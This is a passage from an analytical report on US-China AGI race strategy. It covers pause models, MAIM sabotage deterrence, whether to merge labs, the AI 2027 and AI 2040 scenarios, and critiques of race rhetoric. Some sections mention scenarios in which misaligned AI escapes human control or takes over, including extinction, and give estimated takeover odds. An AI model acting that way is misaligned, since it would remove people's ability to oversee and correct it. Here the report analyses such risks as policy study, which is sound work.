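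Whether a country should pause depends partly on the ratio of two gaps: how much worse a catastrophe would be than living under a rival's domination, and how much better winning would be than living under that domination. For two equal countries in a winner-take-all race with moderate uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that each should pause if the other does when this ratio is at least 0.8, and should pause even if the other races when it is at least 2.2. If the outcome depends more predictably on capability, the thresholds rise to 1.6 and 8.9.

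However, a country that "pauses" in this model stays in the race. With moderate uncertainty, it still has a 32% chance of beating an equally capable rival that races. If its chance were zero, pausing alone would achieve nothing, because the reckless rival would always win. The model therefore supports careful development more clearly than it supports a one-sided halt. In some cases, the leader pauses and a country that is behind races to overtake it, which is a problem for any plan to use a lead for safety work. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

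Restraint thus depends mainly on verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about it because huge data centers are easy to see. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control treaties are rare because inspections good enough to reveal cheating often reveal military secrets too. A superintelligence project might avoid this problem if it were separate from both ordinary business and military AI. But leading labs train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that better algorithms could shrink the clusters that inspectors would have to find. After a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, a training run that had needed 100,000 chips would need one. If the first compression happens, verification based on large data centers may stop working afterward.

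### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that AI progress could speed up very quickly but reject a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this produced only a tenfold speedup, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. It argues that a country running such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

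*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a national project on the grounds that China would see it and stop it. It describes the project as a compound in the desert, visible to satellites and open to attack, with a research staff that would have to include many Chinese citizens. China would have reason to act whether it expected the United States to succeed and dominate it or to lose control of the AI and cause a disaster. Eric Schmidt co-wrote the paper, although his think tank had proposed several national AGI projects two months earlier. The think tank's memo had also asked for plans to disrupt hostile AGI systems, which is a central idea in the paper.

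The authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any country that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks by severity:

1. spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings
2. stealing model weights, or secretly degrading training runs
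3. openly attacking data centers or power plants through computer networks
4. striking them physically
5. threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

One argument is that defending data centers is impractical. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still sabotage it during construction.

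*The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both predict that a country would attack a rival's project to prevent its own defeat. Katzke and Futerman count this as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will prevent the race. They could both be right, depending on whether the threat is believable before a country commits to a project. A government that has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars and promised victory may respond to a threat by speeding up, even if the same threat would have stopped it earlier.

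The historical record does not clearly support the claim that states will act to stop a rival's project, since governments have sometimes accepted a rival's nuclear weapons rather than risk war. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, as a model for covert sabotage. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

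### Detection, thresholds and escalation

MAIM soon drew criticism, including from Michael Mazarr of RAND and from David Abecassis of MIRI, who set out changes it would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is that a rival has to know when to act, and a data center running a million automated researchers may look much like one serving a million customers from the outside. If one of 50 large data centers were running a forbidden project, a detection method with a 90% chance of flagging it and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others would flag two or three innocent sites on average.

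Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to be fairly easy, because a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program could expose a company's plans. They think the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to allow inspections. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing any code. This would reduce false alarms, but it brings MAIM closer to a treaty. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, yet a country that can't detect cheating on a treaty would also struggle to know when to sabotage. MAIM does add a penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks, but it also makes mistakes more dangerous, since a false accusation could lead to an attack instead of a diplomatic complaint.

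Setting a threshold is harder still. The paper's main concern is fully autonomous AI research, but automation has arrived gradually, as the rising success rates of OpenAI's research agents show. Rivals that wait for full autonomy may have little time left to respond, but if they set a lower threshold, existing companies may already have crossed it.

The proposed remedy is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The ladder ranks attacks, but it includes no criteria for which AI projects would justify each one. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, and inspections would help. Someone would still have to decide where to draw the line between them, and each country would prefer a line that its rival had crossed but it had not.

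The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on escalation. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and if deterrence works, it never has to. Under MAIM, a country would have to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that hadn't yet harmed anyone. Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent because the targeted lab may blame its failed training run on a software bug and learn nothing about its rival's resolve. An attack might also delay the project by only a few months, after which the attacker would have to repeat it. Stealing a rival's weights, which MAIM includes as a form of covert sabotage, could speed up the thief's own project.

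Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the damage by building data centers far from cities and improving cyberattacks so that missiles are unnecessary. They would also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, since deterrence works only on those who fear the consequences. They hope the standoff will postpone superintelligence long enough for countries to agree on inspections, and they don't expect it to last for decades. These measures make MAIM less dangerous but don't solve its main problem, which is that leaders would have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to attack another nuclear power.

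### One Western project or several

Whether the United States should merge its labs is a separate question from whether it should race. Forethought tentatively argues against merging them, based on how this would affect the race, security and the concentration of power. The models help explain why the effect on the race is so uncertain.

A merger would remove competition among American companies, but it could make competition with China more hostile. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, with µ set to 1 and enmity at 0.4, the risk of disaster is 50% if four American companies and one Chinese project compete without knowing anyone's capability. If the four companies merge and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to zero. If the merger raises enmity to 1, because each side now faces a national project built to defeat it, the risk returns to 50%. The real numbers are unknown, but a government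 could lose the whole benefit of a merger by presenting the project in a way that raises enmity.

Merging the labs also involves a security trade-off. A thief needs to break into only one of the leading labs. If five equally advanced labs each have a 20% chance of losing their weights, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A single project would be safer unless its risk were more than three times that of each lab. Forethought warns that a merged project would attract more serious attacks, and a threefold increase in risk is quite possible if China concentrates its best spies on one target.

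Unlike a thief, a saboteur needs to disable every lab. If an attack on each of five labs has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of stopping all five is 0.03%, compared with 20% for a single project. Merging may therefore make theft harder and sabotage easier. If MAIM describes the world correctly, easier sabotage is a reason for the United States to keep several labs and for a rival to want it to have only one.

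Forethought's worry about concentrated power centers on how well competing labs can restrain one another, which depends partly on how fast AI advances. At today's pace, a company that abuses its position can lose customers and staff to competitors with similar models. If one company automated its research and pulled several orders of magnitude ahead, its competitors could no longer restrain it, and its chief executive might face fewer formal limits than a president. Rapid acceleration therefore weakens the case for relying on competition, but it doesn't make a government project safe. The United States would still need people outside the leading organization with enough computing power, information and legal authority to resist it.

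### How centralization could help safety

One clear advantage of a central project could be its ability to stop without losing ground to a domestic rival. The government could halt all leading American work with one order, and its intelligence agencies could estimate how long the country could safely wait.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what such a project would need, without recommending that anyone create it. The project would continually assess how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, and would keep the option of giving up the race. It would also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away rivals' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this might be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

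Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block a new training run or deny a model wider access. Before each new stage, staff would have to show that continuing was safe, and either the technical teams or the leadership could call an emergency pause. Separate groups would estimate and manage the risk of catastrophe, so that nobody assessed their own work. Employees who disagreed could have a representative argue their case anonymously. A geopolitics division would prepare for events such as stolen weights, a threatened attack or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

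Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modeled on CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Technical teams would also report at regular intervals (quarterly, for instance), whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time effective compute grew by a set factor. OpenAI's framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six.

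Rapid progress would make these safeguards much harder to apply. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, it doubles every three and a half months, so reports at each doubling would arrive about as often as quarterly ones. If algorithms alone improve by five OOMs a year, effective compute doubles about every three weeks and grows 18-fold between quarterly reports. A board that needed a month to examine each safety case would have to slow the project down or approve systems it had not understood. Hastings-Woodhouse addresses this by asking the board to set limits on automated research in advance and to increase oversight as research speeds up.

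Many of these features don't require a central project. Congress could make private labs protect whistleblowers, report dangerous abilities and separate risk assessment from management. Centralization helps most when several labs would otherwise race, because halting the one project would halt all the leading American work. But centralization would improve safety only if the board were independent enough to stop the project against the president's wishes and Congress defended the board's decision.

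### Two scenarios

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* follow possible decisions month by month or year by year. This detail can reveal problems that a simple game-theoretic model leaves out, such as how two governments would count each other's chips. But the writers choose each event, so a scenario reflects their judgment and can't confirm it.

*AI 2027* assumes that China centralizes its AI research and steals the weights of a leading American model. The American government tightens security and signs defense contracts with the leading company but never fully nationalizes it. A joint committee of executives and officials eventually decides whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee keeps racing and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and a small group is left with enormous power. The AI Futures Project summarizes the forecast as "either extinction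 or irreversible concentration of power". Partial government control prevents neither outcome, because the officials on the committee face the same race as the company.

*AI 2040* moves the default date for full automation of AI research from 2027 to 2030 and describes several options for the United States. In the recommended Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their chips, admit inspectors and pause training runs while they design a lasting system. By the end of that year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. After that, AI companies stay private, but governments control the pace of development and the supply of chips. The companies publish nearly all their research, which lets dozens of them catch up.

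Plan B is much closer to Aschenbrenner's Project. In this plan, the United States merges the staff, chips and algorithms of its major labs into one project under the president, sabotages China's program and uses its larger lead to work on safety. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reports the median estimates of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, for each plan if the United States attempted it from early 2029.

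| Plan | American policy | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slow American labs through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% |
| C | Leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% |

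By these estimates, Plan B is better than an open race, but only five points better than domestic regulation at avoiding a takeover and no better at producing a great future. It also carries a high risk of war. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, so a gap of five points means little, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. The estimates are one well-informed forecaster's beliefs about a national project, and someone who thought a deal with China was impossible could accept all of them and still choose Plan B.

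Plan A also requires a very capable American government. The writer Scott Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. Supporters of a national project also assume that the government will perform well, so a fair comparison of the two plans has to assume equal government competence in both.

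To enforce the deal, the two countries build new data centers where the other could easily seize them, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips abroad before the other could take them. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. This version addresses some of the objections to the original, since inspectors help with detection, the two governments agree on the rules in advance, and the first targets are chips in remote places. But both governments have to accept the arrangement while they still distrust each other, and it has to be in place before either country pulls far ahead.

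## The charge that these writings fuel a race, and the replies

Critics of *Situational Awareness* and the US-China commission's 2024 report argue that such texts help to create the race they describe. In their account, a text asserts that the United States and China are racing to AGI, and American officials accept the idea and act on it. Chinese leaders notice and speed up their own work, which makes the race real. Supporting this argument would require evidence for each step.

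| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A text asserts a race | The claim goes beyond what its author knew about China |
| Officials adopt it | Officials change policy because of the text and would not have done so otherwise |
| Rivals react | Chinese plans or budgets change in response to American words or policies |
| The race becomes real | Both governments spend money or take risks that they would otherwise have avoided |

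The worry about describing AI development as a race predates these writings. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of that description and looked for alternatives that would encourage cooperation.

### What the texts claim about China

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". Reuters printed the remark without challenging it, in a short story that far more people would read than the commission's report. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of the claim in the report and found none. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely notes that the report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it, a point the policy analyst Dean Ball also made.

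Lovely also found basic errors. The commission refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model, though it is a company. These mistakes are a reason to doubt the commission's knowledge of AI, but they are not evidence of what China intends.

Lovely's own evidence about China was fairly thin. It was mainly the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which set a target of a 1 trillion yuan industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market at $155 billion by then, so the target suggests ordinary industrial ambition. But the plan came out five years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Lovely's more important finding is that a commission created to study China published no evidence for one of its members' most alarming claims.

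Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American companies had bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort had. He did not claim that China was already racing, but described what it could do "if and when" its leaders recognized the importance of AGI. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He therefore wanted the United States to assume that it would face a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

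Evidence that China was not racing in 2024 contradicts Helberg but not Aschenbrenner, who would be wrong only if China failed to respond as AI improved. But the same evidence makes the charge against him more serious, because if China had not yet decided to race, American words and actions could still influence its decision.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2017 warning, returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). It concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The fiction in the title is that China is already competing for that dominance. But Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage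 quoted by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

### China's intentions since DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. The model showed that Chinese labs were closer to the leading American ones than many people in Washington had assumed. Since then, the best evidence of Chinese ambition has come from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In February 2025, Alibaba called AGI its primary objective and promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. By that autumn, its chief executive was talking about superintelligence.

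Chinese models have also stayed close to the frontier. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts China behind the United States, but not by years. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

American investment is far larger, however. Large American cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, nearly six times what Alibaba promised to spend over three years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

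The Chinese government's publications show less sign of an AGI race. Its main AI strategy, the "AI Plus" initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, partly to support growth as the population ages. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this commits it to very little. Transformer also reports no effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), summarizing expert panels, also cautions against picturing the two countries in the same race, since American companies emphasize breakthroughs while China emphasizes wide use.

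Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's H200 chips. This is evidence against a crash program to build AGI, since a government in a hurry would probably take every good chip it could get. It isn't evidence against Chinese ambition in AI, because a government preparing for a longer contest might still prefer to build up Huawei.

Readers can also misunderstand what Chinese institutes mean by AGI. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Several leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, think real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A Chinese institute that announces it is working on AGI may therefore be building robots rather than trying to automate AI research.

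Public documents can't rule out a secret Chinese project, but one able to compete with the leading American labs would need a large share of China's limited supply of advanced chips, and the companies that went without would notice. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with far less money than their American rivals, while the government mainly wants AI that is useful to the economy and the state.

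The critics are a small circle, as were the insiders behind the speed claims. The Transformer article is based largely on a paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh and cites Lovely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The documents and spending figures are easier to check, and they support the same conclusion.

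### Whether officials acted because of the texts

The texts reached influential people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized the essays for a general audience within weeks, and Ivanka Trump publicly recommended them that September. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, three months after the commission's report. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and in 2026 the president said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

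But American officials had been hearing similar claims for years, as Transformer's history of the idea shows:

- 2017: Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- 2018: Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation could let Chinese competitors get ahead.
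- 2021: A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips.

The export controls were probably the most important American measure against Chinese AI, and they came 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essays. The 2024 writings can't have caused the controls, although they may have helped keep them in place.

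Many of Trump's officials also had a different race in mind from the one in the essays. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's chief AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, observes that the government treats AI as a contest with a single finish line, but a competition for customers has none. Competing for customers can even be a reason to sell chips to China, which the administration has done and Aschenbrenner would oppose. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further, arguing that the contest with China is not a race at all and isn't worth running.

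Talk of a race can do harm in the United States even if China never responds. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described this tactic as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that arms-race language helps make the largest American AI companies look too strategically important to fail.

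Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted more government control over AI labs, while companies used the same fear of China to ask for less. An author who makes officials afraid of losing a race can't choose which policies those officials adopt in response.

Nobody can observe what officials would have done if these texts had never appeared. DeepSeek released R1 between the commission's report and the Action Plan, and R1 would have alarmed Washington even without them. An internal memo that based a decision on one of the essays, or testimony from an official whose mind an essay had changed, would be much better evidence of their influence than a similar phrase in a speech.

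Even without such evidence, the texts could have mattered. Suppose they raised the chance of an all-out race from 30% to 32%, and that such a race would carry a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe. No count of citations could detect that change, yet the texts would have added 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is a lot for a few documents. So while the lack of proof is a good reason not to blame Aschenbrenner for American policy, it does little to justify authors ignoring the effects of what they publish.

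### How China has reacted

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a snowball effect, in which the United States uses harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. This supports the idea that China reacts to American policy. It is much weaker evidence that China reacts to American essays, because losing Nvidia's best chips would have given China reason to invest in its own even if no one had written them.

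The most direct evidence about the effect of rhetoric is an anecdote. Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and it concerns an official plan, which a foreign government would take more seriously than an essay. But it shows how threatening language from Washington could start a reaction by weakening the people in Beijing who favor caution.

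Aschenbrenner expected China to respond to the technology itself. He reasoned that Chinese leaders, like American leaders, would see what was at stake as AI began to automate software engineering and companies reached enormous valuations. This is plausible, and if he is right, one more essay does little to fuel a race.

By the autumn of 2026, AI had advanced a great deal and American officials had talked about a race for years, yet China had announced no crash program for AGI. So far this counts against both the critics, who feared that race talk would provoke such a program, and Aschenbrenner, who thought that progress in AI would. Either could still turn out to be right, since China's government could change its plans before it publishes a new five-year plan.

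### The missile gap and the German bomb

In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favor of the Soviet Union. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960. Obsolete recounts that new intelligence then showed the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The American buildup continued despite this finding and eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for having fewer intercontinental missiles. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had more of them than the United States.

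The missile gap fits the charge better than any other historical case, since a false claim preceded an American buildup and then a Soviet one. But Khrushchev had encouraged the fear himself by boasting about Soviet missile production, and two hostile nuclear powers would probably have built many missiles anyway. A false belief about Chinese AGI could also last longer, because satellites could settle the earlier argument by counting missiles but cannot show a government's intentions or the quality of its algorithms.

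The Manhattan Project began from another mistaken estimate. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no serious bomb program. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed. Einstein later said that he would not have urged Roosevelt to act if he had known that Germany would fail.

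The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when the Manhattan Project began. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Continuing for that reason was harder to justify once it no longer applied. The lesson for an AGI project is to keep checking whether the rival exists and to decide in advance what to do if it doesn't.

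American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. They tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Hastings-Woodhouse uses both errors to show why a government AGI project would need good intelligence about its rivals, and sees a similar danger of overestimating China in the panic over DeepSeek.

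The Soviet case also shows that rivals can react to silence. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. Reports from Soviet spies mattered more, but the letter is evidence against the view that planning an AGI project quietly would avoid a reaction.

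Rebecca Gibbons, writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks in September 2026, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course. A nuclear weapon does harm when a leader decides to use it, whereas an AI model can do harm after its release, when many people use it for purposes its developer never chose. AI has no single moment comparable to a launch, and a country that reached AGI first would still have to deal with its dangers.

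Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, just as the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have tried to limit it. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who treats control of nuclear weapons as the proven model for superintelligence, because a government project that copied it closely would still leave the decision to one person, the president instead of a chief executive.

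### Amodei's entente and Tegmark's attack

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues for staying ahead of China. He sees no reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, because it could also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore recommends an "entente strategy", an idea he credits to a RAND draft.

Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build more powerful systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated and would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage" and bring about an "eternal 1991", in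 which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the strategy within days in an essay, *The Hopium Wars*. His main objection is that the democracies would not be able to control what they built. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the contest is a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

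Tegmark wants each country to set binding safety standards for its own companies. These would allow "tool AI", meaning systems that help with tasks such as medical research while people stay in control, and forbid systems that nobody knows how to control. He thinks the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, without having to trust the other, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. The two could then press other countries to adopt the same standards.

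Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", in which the first country to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power, and an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of it. People who hold these views largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments deserves more weight if the chance of losing control is 1%, but if it is 50%, Tegmark is right that building superintelligence first is hardly a victory.

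The AI researcher Katja Grace, who blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the behavior of labs and governments can't answer this question. Grace imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so their chess won't win them anything. Companies and countries can likewise race toward AGI when going fast is bad even for the winner.

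Both proposals depend on how China behaves. Tegmark's proposal works only if Chinese leaders share the fear of losing control, and if both governments can tell a safe tool from a dangerous system before someone builds it. A country that believed it could control AGI would have no selfish reason to hold back. Amodei's plan requires China to stay behind while a coalition openly tries to outmatch and isolate it. That plan could do more to provoke a race than Helberg's remark to Reuters, because it is a plan to defeat China from the head of a company that could help carry it out.

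Amodei also has a commercial interest in the idea of a lasting lead. Anthropic told potential investors in a 2023 pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That prediction looks doubtful, since Chinese models are only months behind the leaders.

### The replies

Defenders of *Situational Awareness* could say that it only forecasts a race, much as Aschenbrenner calls his prediction of a government project descriptive. This does not answer the charge, because even an accurate forecast can influence events. A newspaper that predicts a bank run can start one. Aschenbrenner also asks readers to act, writing that the free world must prevail and that the "torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first".

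As for officials adopting the idea, Aschenbrenner argues that the government will eventually get involved, so it is better to plan early than to panic later. This is a good argument for briefing officials and improving security. But it does not justify exaggerating what China is doing, and officials could prepare without a public call to race like the commission's. The missile gap also shows that early action can be expensive when the intelligence behind it is wrong.

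Another reply, mainly from defenders of the essays, is that the race would exist without them because companies were already racing. Anthropic's pitch deck and Google's response to ChatGPT, which both predate *Situational Awareness*, are evidence for this. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, slowed only by money and physical limits.

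The reply is convincing about the companies, which had plenty of commercial reasons to hurry, but less convincing about governments. A company that falls behind loses customers, whereas a state that fears permanent military defeat might sabotage its rival or go to war. A text that helped turn the commercial race into a military one would have made it much more dangerous, even if AI advanced no faster. Ferguson's claim that the superpowers are racing can also be true of chips and military AI even if China's government has no AGI project.

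Aschenbrenner's most ambitious reply accepts that there will be a race and argues that the United States should lead it, because a secure lead buys time for safety. The pseudonymous writer Gwern challenged this idea in a comment that Obsolete reprinted. Suppose the United States wins by a year, which is quite likely if nobody else is racing. Other countries would then know that AGI is possible and start crash programs to copy or steal it. Gwern asks what the United States would do with its year. It could try to cripple Chinese AI through hacking, seek international approval for air strikes, sell China access, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Asking the AGI for a better plan would not help if the only workable plans are ones the country's leaders have already rejected.

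The commission has no answer to Gwern's question. Aschenbrenner answers that the United States would use its lead to offer China and others a deal that limits the spread of superintelligence and sets safety rules. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that this plan assumes the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either pressure China into accepting its terms or disarm it without intolerable harm. The plan also assumes the United States would care about the safety rules, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote that paper, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

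The size of the lead now also weakens this reply. Aschenbrenner says a two-year lead would leave room for caution but a two-month lead would not. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind, the United States is closer to the two-month lead he called most dangerous than to the two-year lead he hoped for. Better security might widen the gap, but it won't restore a two-year lead if Chinese labs are keeping up mainly through their own research.

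Aschenbrenner and Amodei both reply to the objection that rivals will react. They argue that a coalition willing to share the benefits of AI would give other countries less reason to compete. Their model is Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The program gave many smaller countries a reason to cooperate with the United States, but it did not remove the main rival's motive to compete. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and kept building more.

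The same is probably true of AI. A promise of cheap medicines and faster growth might persuade Brazil or Indonesia not to start a superintelligence project. But in Aschenbrenner's version, China would get its offer only after it had clearly lost, and in Amodei's, only after the coalition had isolated it. Until then, it would have good reason to try to catch up. An earlier offer, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, would answer the objection better, but the coalition would have to share something valuable with a country it was still trying to beat.

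Sharing the benefits of a technology can also spread the capability itself. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. An AI system that helps a country design vaccines might also help it design biological weapons, so the coalition would have to decide how much of the technology it could safely share.

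## The forecast of a government project compared with what governments did

By early December 2026, the US government could influence when companies released their best AI models and who used them, but it had not merged the labs or set out to build AGI itself. Aschenbrenner had called a government project inevitable. Part of his forecast was only that the state would be heavily involved "in one form or another", which arguably happened in 2026. He also predicted particular events and gave dates.

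### The forecast, part by part

| Forecast | Date given | Record to early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | A commission proposed one in 2024; by 2026 the main debate was about release controls, public stakes and slowdowns | Partly met |
| The national-security state becomes heavily involved | By 2028 | Officials get early access to models and have forced a withdrawal, but companies still run the research | Partly met |
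| Leading labs merge "voluntarily" | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merger | Not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By about 2028 | No such appropriation; private investors are paying | Not yet due |
| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of it | Not yet due |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | No firm date | No coalition | Unmet |

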